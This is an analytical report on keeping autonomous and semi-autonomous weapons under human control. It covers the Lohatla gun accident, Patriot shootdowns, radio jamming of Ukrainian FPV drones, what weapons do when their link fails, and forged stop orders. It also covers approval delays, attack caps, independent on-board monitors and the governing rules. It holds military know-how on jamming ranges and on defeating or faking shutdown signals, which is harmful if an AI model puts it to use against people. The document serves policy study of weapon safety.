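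The length of the burst is uncertain. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted the minister as saying that the shots took an eighth of a second. A single barrel would have to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute to do that, far too fast for a gun of this kind. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gave eight shells in two seconds. Even two seconds would hardly have been long enough for someone to see the gun turn, understand the danger and reach a switch. The official account does not mention the officer who reportedly tried to stop the gun.

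In January 2008 the military's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. It also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, which the manufacturer had not reported to South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, a police investigation also ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

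A mechanical fault is the better explanation. The gun was in manual mode, so a computer fault is less likely to have made it swing, and the sheared pins are physical evidence that other guns had a similar weakness. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that an expert from the defence publisher Jane's also suspected a mechanical failure within days, though he thought a shell had jammed in the breech.

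It is less clear why nothing blocked the gun's swing. Young argued that mechanical end-stops should have kept the gun inside its firing arc and disconnected its electric and hydraulic systems. He said they were apparently missing, which he considered negligence. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, asked similar questions about the gun's fixed safety pins. The public could not check the full report for answers. After a later defence minister confirmed that the report was complete, Groenewald demanded that the government publish it, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. *Accident investigation* (Kirsten, 2008) confirms only that the board had set up a technical committee to examine the failure.

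Lohatla is therefore weak evidence about autonomous targeting, because no software chose the soldiers as targets, but it is better evidence of how quickly a gun can do harm. The other crews stood in a row beside the gun, so even a burst of a second or two could hit many of them. A stop button could at best have shortened the burst, while a solid end-stop might have prevented the gun from pointing at the soldiers. If the manufacturer had warned South Africa about the failure abroad, the army could have inspected its guns before anyone died.

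### Mistakes that crews caught

Investigators can reconstruct a shootdown from wreckage, recordings and witnesses, but a crew that recognises a false target and holds its fire may leave no public record. We therefore cannot tell from the accidents above how often supervision works. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns in 2003 could have happened if the computer had produced two false targets and the crews had stopped neither, or if it had produced 200 and the crews had stopped 198. Human supervision would have prevented none of the mistakes in the first case and 99 percent of them in the second.

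A few anecdotes suggest that some errors did not end in a shootdown, but they don't show how many. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during the 1991 war, when crews were using Patriot's automatic mode. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who recalled a technician from Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, bursting through the door and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the crew were about to fire at a friendly aircraft, the technician may have prevented a first wrongful attack.

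The records of the known accidents are also incomplete. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary says that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The Navy removed the names of those responsible, and any punishments, from its report on the Gettysburg.

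Not every friendly-fire decision during the invasion involved automation. The Defense Science Board also describes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. Comparing automated weapons with human judgement would require a count of errors for both, including errors caught in time.

Newer weapons may behave differently. The Patriots of 2003 ran older software, and the South African army had commissioned its Oerlikon guns in 1991. Better sensors could make some of these mistakes rarer.

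## Shutdown signals when radio links are jammed or absent

In the accidents above, the crews were at the controls of their weapons or beside them. But a drone's operator may be ten kilometres away, and his stop order has to reach the drone by radio.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* gives failing radio links as a reason for wanting autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, likewise argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these weapons are increasingly critical because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications". A force that buys autonomous weapons for this reason will use them mostly where a shutdown signal is least likely to get through.

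### How often links fail in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video goggles and usually crashes into the target with an explosive charge. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports results from his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers brought down about 3 percent because nobody had warned the team, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3 percent. In total, radio trouble ended roughly 37 percent of sorties, while 43 percent hit the intended target and exploded.

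These figures come from one team in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front. They leave out missions that the team refused because it expected interference, which makes the problem look smaller. But commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly running, which raised losses.

The link also tends to fail as the drone nears its target, when losing it matters most. Buildings and hills start to block the signal as an FPV drone descends. Jajcay writes that pilots sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum will carry it there. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour needs 12 to 18 seconds to cover that distance.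 The sentry's operator in the earlier example took 6 seconds to stop the gun, so an equally quick pilot could call off a mistaken attack if the jammer had not cut the link.

Jajcay's team used unencrypted analogue radios. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, reports a gradual move to digital video links that hop between frequencies. The drones' operating frequencies have also spread from two main bands in 2023 to a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the jammers along the front can fully cover. But jamming still works. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days* reports that the unit brought the drones down without firing a shot at them. Neither source gives a failure rate comparable to Jajcay's, so it is unclear whether links now fail more or less often.

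A company can also cut a link. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, which weakened Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Any stop order sent over the same service would also have failed.

The evidence on ground robots is thinner. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, counts more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026. She lists broken communications among the frequent causes of robot losses, alongside mines, drones, gunfire and difficult terrain, but gives no rate. One robot briefly lost its link during a 12-hour trip to fetch a wounded soldier, who survived. Most of these missions provide little evidence about weapons; in the 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up only 2 percent of ground-robot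 tasks.

### A cable instead of a radio

Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, and jammers cannot block this signal. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. The pilot can follow a target down a stairwell or into a basement, where a radio drone would lose its signal, and still has video and working controls in the last seconds before impact.

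For preventing a first wrongful attack, a fibre-optic link is a better answer to jamming than giving the drone more autonomy, because the person who might notice the mistake can still act on it. But the fibre can snag on trees, and Jajcay writes that a snag can mean losing control. In mid-2025, he put the price of a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre at about twice that of a similar radio model. Designers still have to decide what the drone does if the fibre breaks.

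### Which tasks the drone takes over

Drone makers have also responded to jamming by moving work from the pilot to the drone. A widely used Ukrainian system called VGI-9, which CSIS describes from interviews with drone manufacturers, works in these steps:

1. Before the mission, the crew enters a PIN code to activate the targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching the video and a display of signal quality.
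3. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.
4. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks the system onto it.
5. The drone steers itself into the selected point, with or without a link.

Cruise control is a simple form of autonomous navigation. The last step is final guidance, for which a person still selects the target. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, explains that drones with final guidance store an image of the target and follow it, but cannot tell targets apart by themselves. Target recognition software helps somewhat by marking likely vehicles or soldiers on the screen. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes it as a way to help operators recognise objects and lock on.

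Autonomous target selection goes further, because no person has confirmed the object that the drone attacks. The evidence for its use is much weaker.

| Task on board | Who selects the target | Evidence from Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation through jamming | The pilot, later | In use; makers supply many of the performance figures |
| Final guidance | The pilot, before lock-on | In use on both sides, with mixed results |
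| Target recognition | The pilot, with suggestions from software | In use on some drones |
| Target selection | The drone | Reported for a Russian drone in test groups; claimed for a Ukrainian "mothership" |

Stepanenko's Russian example is a drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. The account is based on a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert's observations in May 2025. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six. A Ukrainian minister announced a mothership that could find targets by itself and attack them with two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away. Stepanenko wrote that it was unclear how autonomous either country's motherships really were, and that neither army was using AI drones at scale.

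In later accounts, people are still in charge of most attacks. One of Molloy's interviewees said producers were working on fully autonomous interceptor drones but were "not there yet". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* describes a defence AI centre that wants AI throughout the Ukrainian military, with humans still pulling the trigger. Reports of robot battles can make the machines seem more autonomous than they were. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes two ground robots and three aerial drones killing a five-man Russian squad, but human operators were controlling all five machines.

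Makers' figures for final guidance also warrant caution. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that target recognition works at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. But in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. He had little reason to criticise his own product, so his account deserves weight. Stepanenko also describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

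With final guidance, a pilot whose link is jammed can prevent a wrong attack only before he locks on. If he has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, and the picture becomes clear only during the dive, he cannot stop the attack. If the weapon selects its own target, he may lose his link before there is any mistake to notice.

### What a weapon does when its link fails

Suppose an enemy squad jams the radio link to a sentry robot guarding a fence. If the robot is built to disable its gun when the link fails, the squad has disarmed it without firing a shot. If the robot keeps operating, the squad gains nothing by jamming, but the operator can no longer stop the gun by radio when it aims at a farmer.

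A base can avoid this choice by connecting its sentry to the control room with a buried cable. A robot that patrols several kilometres away usually cannot be wired this way, so its designers have to decide what it does when it loses its link.

| Behaviour | Effect on a wrong attack | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | Prevents one that has not begun | The weapon is useless while the jamming lasts | A drone uses up its battery; a stationary robot is easy to hit |
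| Return to base | Prevents one that has not begun | The weapon leaves the area | The weapon has to find its way without the operator and perhaps without satellites |
| Land or stop | Prevents one that has not begun | A chance to capture the weapon | A loaded weapon lies where anyone may find it |
| Continue within preset limits | Does not prevent one inside the limits | Little | Nobody can correct a mistake until the link returns |

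Foster-Miller's robot belongs in the first row and the Army laboratory's drones belong in the last, though they were unarmed. Preset limits (see the next section) can restrict the place, time and type of target.

The cheapest weapons may not have all four options. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation to guide them home, and they could not really hover. Jamming made them fall out of the sky. CSIS calls VGI-9's cruise control a "fail-safe" because it prevents such crashes. But an armed drone that keeps flying without its pilot can still endanger the people below, though in this mode it has not yet locked onto anything.

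Armies have a strong reason to let weapons continue an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. Suppose an army flies 10,000 sorties and enemy jamming affects 31 percent of them, as it did in Jajcay's team, always after the pilot has locked on. Suppose also that pilots with a working link would call off 2 percent of attacks in the final seconds after noticing a mistake (an invented figure). If every jammed drone disarms itself, the army loses 3,100 attacks, of which 62 were mistakes. If every jammed drone continues and its guidance works perfectly, the army carries out 3,038 intended attacks and 62 mistaken ones. A commander short of weapons would probably accept that, especially if he expected the mistakes to hit damaged vehicles rather than civilians.

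Jamming can also ground the enemy's own drones. Jajcay writes that Russian drones could not fly while Russian jammers were running. An enemy who wanted to keep a self-safing weapon disarmed for hours might have to ground his own drones for the same period. This weakens the military argument against safing, but only where both sides use similar radios. It does not apply to an attacker who needs only a minute to get past a sentry.

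A portable jammer can also protect people from a mistaken attack. Ukrainian infantry often carry small jammers and, according to Jajcay, switch them on when they hear a drone, without waiting to learn whose it is. If a Ukrainian pilot mistakes them for Russians, the jammer may stop the attack even though he hasn't noticed his error. Civilians rarely have jammers, and final guidance largely removes this protection for soldiers too, because it is designed to keep the drone on course through jamming.

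### Why a hard kill does not solve the problem

A jammer can block a radio-triggered hard kill as easily as a soft kill. A separate radio on another frequency gives the operator a second way to send the shutdown signal, but it also fails if the enemy jams both frequencies or a hill blocks the signal.

A shutdown button on the hull needs no radio, but nobody can press one on a drone in flight, and few soldiers would cross a minefield to reach a malfunctioning gun. Armies send robots to such places because people cannot safely go there. Bidochko describes an area near the front so dangerous that Ukraine lost six robots trying to fetch one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back.

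An automatic shutdown trigger works without a radio link or a person nearby. A timer can cut the firing circuit after 20 minutes, and a position sensor can cut it when the robot leaves its area. Either would limit the damage from an out-of-control robot, but neither can detect that a man is carrying a shovel rather than a weapon. A device that could do so reliably would be a second target-recognition system, and engineers would do better to use it to block the shot than to cut the power afterwards.

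A hard kill that cuts a drone's power in flight may leave live explosives on the ground, unless the designers have also made the warhead safe. Ordinary strikes can leave them too. Jajcay reports that in about 10 percent of sorties the drone hit its target but the charge did not explode.

### Recalling a weapon after launch

Even after launch, an operator can sometimes prevent the first wrongful attack by diverting the weapon or aborting its mission. How late they can do so depends on the weapon and, in most cases, on its communications link.

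| Weapon | What a person can do after launch or firing | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet or mortar shell | Nothing | Before firing |
| Harpy | Its maker lists no abort function | Probably before launch |
| Harop | Abort the attack | Not stated by the maker |
| Tactical Tomahawk | Redirect the missile | Not established here |
| Patriot interceptor | Abort the missile | Not established here |
| AGM-130 | Steer it away | Three seconds before impact in the 1999 case |
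| FPV drone flown by hand | Steer it away | Until the radio link fails, often near the ground |
| FPV drone with VGI-9 | Make small corrections after lock-on | Until the radio link fails |
| FPV drone on a fibre | Steer it away | Until impact, unless the fibre breaks |

VGI-9's corrections are meant for choosing a weak spot on a tank, and CSIS does not mention a command that cancels the lock. A small correction might make the drone miss a motorcycle but not a house. Another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, is developing a version of its system in which the pilot takes back control after the drone drops a bomb. The pilot could then save the drone for another mission, but it would be too late to stop the bomb.

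Signal delay shortens the time in which a pilot can still call off an attack. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who sees his mistake when the drone appears to be 40 metres from the target may already be too late. A diverted weapon also needs a safe place to come down. The F-15E crew that spared a Serbian church had an empty field within reach, but a pilot over a crowded town may not.

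Some future weapons may be impossible to recall. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that uses image-recognition software to search for its target in a place without communications, so nobody can overrule it after launch. He argues that human judgement is still present because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. That is a reasonable account of who is responsible, but only checks made before launch could protect an airliner that strays into the missile's view a minute later.

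### False stop orders

An enemy who cannot block a stop command might try to fake one. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that outsiders could jam, hack or otherwise disrupt ground robots' data links, and in civilian settings might even take control of a vehicle. A kill switch that accepted anyone's signal would let an enemy disarm every robot in range. Defense One adds that the danger grows with autonomy, because an intruder would only have to change the machine's general instructions, not steer it.

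Authentication is the usual protection against forged messages. The operator's device and the robot share a secret key, which the device uses to add a short code to each message. The robot ignores any message with the wrong code. The code should also depend on the time or on a running count, so that a copy of an old order does not work. Heartbeats need the same protection, because an enemy who imitated them could keep a gun live after its operator had lost contact.

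Authentication does not prevent jamming, and it can make a genuine stop command fail, because a robot with an outdated key would reject its own operator's order. Forces do make such mistakes. The Patriot battery in the Tornado accident, for example, was missing a code. A crew can reduce the risk by testing the stop command before every mission, as Foster-Miller's start-up routine partly does.

Designers can also make a robot easier to stop than to re-arm, because rejecting a real stop order may kill the farmer, while obeying a false one leaves the base without a gun for a while. The robot could accept a stop order from several people, including nearby soldiers, but accept an order to re-arm only from its operator and only after stricter checks. An enemy who captured a soldier's device could then disarm the robot but not re-arm it.

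Authentication doesn't help when an authorised person sends the wrong message. The operator who released the safety lock on the Navy's drone boat in 2025 was a genuine operator, so even a perfect authentication system would have accepted his order.

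## Safeguards that act before the first attack

A commander who can't count on a stop order getting through can restrict the weapon before it fires. He can require approval or a delay before an attack, confine the weapon to certain places, times and targets, limit the number of attacks, or add a separate device that can block the shot. All of these except limiting the number of attacks can prevent a first wrongful attack. They prevent different mistakes, and each makes it harder to attack a real enemy.

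### Approval for every target

A weapon that needs approval for every target holds its fire if the operator doesn't respond, whereas a supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. If the operator has fallen asleep, a supervised sentry gun that misidentifies a farmer as a combatant will shoot him.

Requiring approval lets an operator stop an attack when he can see the machine's mistake, such as a shovel labelled as a weapon in a clear picture, or work it out from other information, such as a radio message that a friendly patrol is near the fence. It doesn't help when he makes the same mistake as the machine because the picture is blurred or he accepts the label on his screen, as many participants did in the experiments on automation bias.

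People also misidentify targets without a machine's help. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan. He writes that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there, and that human operators made most of those errors. This shows that a human decision is a fallible check, but not that machines would have done better, because people probably chose most of the targets in that war.

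Designers can make it harder to approve an attack by accident or out of habit. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group of scientists who want to ban autonomous weapons, suggests that an operator might have to take an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to select an ambiguous target and another to start the attack. Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if he doesn't. At the fence, this would mean judging the picture without the word "intruder" on it. The requirement would reduce automation bias, but they also rule out relying on any "preprocessing of raw data", and even an ordinary thermal image needs some processing before a person can look at it.

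Approval requires time, staff and a working communications link. Work gives the example of the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that releases 40 small munitions called skeets over a group of armoured vehicles. Each skeet finds its own vehicle within seconds, so he calculates that approving every attack would take 40 operators. He also warns that a blanket rule requiring live supervision could lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which are less precise and might kill more civilians.

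But the skeets are an extreme case. Someone chooses the group of vehicles before the release, and the skeets search a small area for a short time. A sentry that selects one target an hour needs little of an operator's time. Scharre argued that for many weapons an operator could authorise targets without adding much delay, because the operator would not also have to steer the weapon.

### A compulsory delay

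With a compulsory delay, the weapon selects a target, alerts the operator and counts down. It fires when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it, so the delay lengthens the veto window. In the earlier timing example, the sentry fired 2 seconds after selecting the first of ten farm workers, and then every 3 seconds. The operator's stopping time was 6 seconds. Suppose the army now makes the sentry wait 8 seconds.

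| When the error becomes visible | Bursts with the original 2 seconds | Bursts with 8 seconds before the first burst only | Bursts with 8 seconds before every burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At impact, a second after the first burst | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the operator can see the mistake at once, his stop command takes effect 2 seconds before the gun would have fired, and nobody comes under fire. If he can see it only when the first worker falls, the countdown does not protect that worker. Repeating the countdown before every burst would protect the next two workers, because the stop command would take effect before the second burst.

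A delay can also help if the picture becomes clearer during the countdown. The farmer may turn so that the blade of the shovel shows, or the weapon's software may correct itself, as the RAF's inquiry thought the Patriot computer would probably have done with the Tornado. The delay gives no protection if the operator isn't looking or the picture stays ambiguous. It also has a military drawback, because a real attacker at the fence, running at 5 metres a second, would cover 40 metres in those 8 seconds.

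In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. A commander could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. The law would also exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

ARI argues that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimally useful understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from enemy in combat. The driver study is a weak basis for a number in a weapons law, because a sentry's operator has to judge a stranger's intentions rather than the positions of other cars.

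ARI calls 5 seconds a deliberately conservative minimum and says that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Even with that minimum, the operator in the timing example would be a second too late. ARI also argues, in discussing Patriot, that an operator with 10 seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. If that is right, a 5-second minimum is too short for such decisions.

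The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the 5 seconds run out. ARI wants weapons to normally wait for approval, which suggests that the weapon should keep holding its fire. But a minimum wait only guarantees the operator a chance to object. If Congress required only the 5-second wait, a sentry could wait 5 seconds and then shoot the farmer while its operator was looking at another screen.

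### Incoming missiles

Waiting to fire can kill people when the target is a missile flying towards a ship or a base. Gubrud and Altmann would ban most autonomous weapons but exempt systems that intercept missiles and shells. An exempt system would need human supervision and would have to defend a place or vehicle with people in it. It would wait for a human decision whenever a human could still react, and fire by itself only when safety required it. Gubrud and Altmann would never allow automatic fire at people, so the sentry at the fence could not shoot the farmer without a human decision.

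The delay would therefore vary with the threat. Suppose a ship has to launch its interceptor at least 10 seconds (an invented figure) before a missile would hit.

| Time to impact when the radar detects the missile | Longest wait under Gubrud and Altmann's rule | Result of a fixed 5-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 30 seconds | Launch with 35 seconds left, in time |
| 13 seconds | 3 seconds | Launch with 8 seconds left, too late |
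| 10 seconds | None | Launch with 5 seconds left, too late |

ARI's exclusion is reasonable in the last two cases, where a fixed delay would doom the ship. But the exclusion would apply to a type of system, so the crew could also lose the guaranteed 5 seconds in the first case, when there would be plenty of time for them. Patriot and Aegis would probably both qualify for the exclusion, so ARI's minimum might not cover Patriot, even though ARI uses the Patriot shootdowns as its main evidence that supervision fails under time pressure. Gubrud and Altmann's rule suits missile defence better because it preserves whatever time the crew has.

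Their rule can make a ship more likely to be hit even when the interceptor leaves in time. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile. A ship that fires early and has time for a second attempt fails only if both miss, which happens 4 percent of the time if the two attempts are independent. A ship that waits until the last moment gets one attempt and fails 20 percent of the time. A captain might reasonably refuse to take that risk with his crew unless he had reason to doubt the target. The choice gets harder when several missiles arrive together, since the crew has to consider each one while the deadlines for the others approach.

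The rule also depends on the classification it is supposed to check. If the computer misclassifies a friendly jet as a missile, it will calculate the deadline as if the jet were a missile, and the system will fire if the crew is still undecided at that point. The ban on automatic attacks against people would not protect the pilot either, because the computer would be treating the jet as an unmanned target.

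### Limits on area, time and target

Before sending a weapon out, its crew can restrict where and for how long it may search, and what it may attack. The weapon compares its position with the permitted area, its clock with the permitted period, and each object it detects with a library of approved targets. It holds its fire if any of these doesn't match. Since the limits are stored on board, they work without a radio link.

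How well geographic limits on a weapon prevent wrongful attacks depends on what is inside the area. The US Navy's CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine anchored in deep water that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. Robert Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because CAPTOR ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in the deep water around it, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid.

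Another American weapon, LOCAAS, was a small flying munition for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. The tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A data link would have let a person check the target, but would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam.

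Searching a smaller area makes a wrongful first attack less likely, which a shutdown switch cannot do. Suppose the search area contains ten civilian lorries that look somewhat like missile launchers, and the software has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a launcher. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. In an area half the size, with five such lorries, it falls to about 4.9 percent. But the smaller area may leave out the real launcher.

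These limits stop a weapon that strays, runs past its time or meets an object unlike anything in its library, but they don't prevent an attack on a wrong target that satisfies all of them. The farmer is beside the fence at night, and the software has classified him as an armed intruder. A limit on target type would protect him only if it excluded all people, which would also protect a real intruder. That limit depends on the weapon's own recognition software to decide whether an object matches the library. Limits on place and time rely on simpler measurements and are less likely to fail for the same reason as the targeting, though an enemy who jams satellite navigation may give the weapon a false position.

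*Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), includes restrictions of this kind. It lists limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and it mentions a defined perimeter and timely deactivation. The draft is not binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), governments agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, without committing to a binding treaty.

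### A cap on attacks

An attack cap locks a weapon after a set number of attacks until an operator renews approval. With a cap of one, the sentry fires at the first farm worker and then locks its gun, which protects the other nine even if the operator is asleep or the radio is jammed. The cap does not protect the first worker, because the sentry still has its one permitted attack when it selects him.

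The cap still helps limit repeated attacks. It works before anyone understands the fault, and the operator can check what the gun hit before allowing another attack. But the cap applies to each weapon separately, so if 20 sentries share a faulty update and each has a cap of one attack, they can carry out 20 wrongful attacks before all of them lock. The base could set a single cap for the whole group, but the sentries would then have to communicate with each other or with a central computer.

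Designers also have to define what counts as an attack. Foster-Miller's robot fires about 22 rounds in one automatic burst, so even a cap of one burst would let it hit several people standing together.

If ten people assaulted a position, a sentry capped at one attack would stop after the first person. Raising the cap to five would help the defenders but would also allow up to five wrongful attacks. An enemy who knew the cap could use it up with decoys, then jam the link so that the operator could not renew it. If the operator has time for only one decision, he does more good by approving the first target than by deciding after the first attack.

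### An independent monitor on board

An independent monitor is a separate device that checks a machine's actions and blocks forbidden ones, whatever the main software orders. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University designed one for the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an experimental uncrewed ground vehicle meant to weigh 8.5 tonnes and reach 80 kilometres an hour. Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009), in *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, describe the main controller of such a vehicle as often complex and flexible. They put the safety functions into a much smaller program that engineers could check thoroughly.

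The monitor stops the vehicle if any of the following happens:

- the operator orders an emergency stop;
- the operator's control unit stops sending valid messages;
- the vehicle's main controller stops sending valid commands;
- the vehicle exceeds the speed limit that the operator has set;
- two separate measurements of its speed disagree.

The last rule came from a weakness in the first version, in which the monitor took its speed readings from an outside supplier's motor controllers. The engineers could not fully check how those controllers worked, so they added separate sensors in the wheel hubs and wired them straight to the monitor. The mechanical brakes stay off only while they receive a signal, so they engage if the monitor cuts the signal or the signal is lost. If the monitor fails one of its own checks, another hardware circuit stops the vehicle. The vehicle can move again only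 when all the rules hold and the operator has reset the system.

Wagner and colleagues limited the first version of the monitor to driving hazards. They give a plan for testing it but no results. Neither they nor the project page, Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs*, mentions a weapon, so these documents give no evidence that anyone has tested the monitor on one. A later monitor by Kane, Chowdhury and Datta, described in *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle*, found breaches of several safety requirements in recorded test data. This shows that a monitor can detect some real faults, but the vehicle was unarmed, and the monitor checked recordings, so it could not have prevented the breaches.

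The best operational evidence comes from aircraft. According to NASA, an automatic system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and 2015 and on the F-35 in late 2019. It had saved nine lives by the time of NASA's report. The system only has to detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it can respond by steering away.

Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) set out conditions that help explain this success. Engineers must be able to specify clearly what the monitor should check, keep the monitor independent of the system it watches, and give it an effective action to take when something goes wrong. On a weapon, the action is simple, because the monitor can cut the firing circuit. Specifying what to check is the hard part, because a sensor can measure whether a vehicle exceeds 20 kilometres an hour but not whether a person is a civilian.

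A monitor on the sentry could therefore enforce the simpler rules well. With its own sensor on the gun mount, it could block any shot towards the barracks, outside the permitted hours or beyond the attack cap. It might have blocked the gun at Lohatla from firing along the row of other guns, although a solid end-stop would have been simpler. It would not stop the sentry from shooting the farmer if he stood in a permitted direction during permitted hours.

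Software that enforces legal rules can still allow a wrongful attack if it receives false information. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a program that holds an autonomous system to formally written social, legal and ethical rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that certain attacks go ahead only if separate legal checks for several designated officers all allow them, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. It leaves the details of applying this to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. If every check received the same false report of an armed intruder, they could all apply their rules correctly and still allow the shot.

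Engineers could instead have the monitor identify the target separately and block the shot unless its result matched the main software's. Suppose each program mistakes one farmer in 100 for an intruder. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake only once in 10,000 cases. But if both use the same thermal camera and one mistakes a shovel for a rifle, the other probably will too, and the rate could stay close to one in 100. A second kind of sensor, such as a daylight camera with a floodlight, would make the errors more independent, though the light would also show an attacker where the sentry was. The extra check would also block more shots at real intruders. If each program independently failed to recognise 5 percent of them, the gun would hold its fire against nearly 10 percent.

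## What laws and military rules require, and the dispute over them

An army can choose freely among these safeguards unless a law or military rule requires one. The rules that deal most directly with stopping an attack are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a set of US safety precepts for unmanned systems, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and a UN draft on autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of wars between states. The safety precepts update a 2007 US military safety guide. Demmick and Fornoff (2018) presented them at a robotics conference in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*.

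| Text | Before an attack | While it is under way | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic testing and training; senior officials approve many autonomous weapons twice | End the engagement or ask the operator if the weapon cannot stay within its limits | Monitor weapons in service and collect data |
| US safety precepts (2018) | Load or energise the weapon as late as possible | Operator takes control of a robot that behaves unsafely, and can end its mission | Treat the robot as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe |
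| Article 57 (1977) | Verify the target; choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Cancel or suspend the attack if a mistake becomes apparent | No specific duty |
| UN draft (December 2025) | Limit targets, area, duration and number of engagements | Be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-deactivation | Investigate possible violations |

None of these texts sets a time limit, in seconds, for a stop to work, and they differ on when someone must stop a weapon.

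### Ending an engagement under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

This rule can prevent a first wrongful attack. Suppose the sentry robot starts tracking a man inside its permitted area, and he walks out before the gun fires. The robot would have to hold its fire or ask the operator. But the rule does not help the farmer with the shovel, because he is inside the area during permitted hours, so the robot's software would treat shooting him as completing the engagement as intended.

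In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) reads the rule more strictly, writing that a weapon that cannot get guidance must destroy itself or return to base. Neither action is in the rule, so a sentry weapon could comply by staying where it is and holding its fire.

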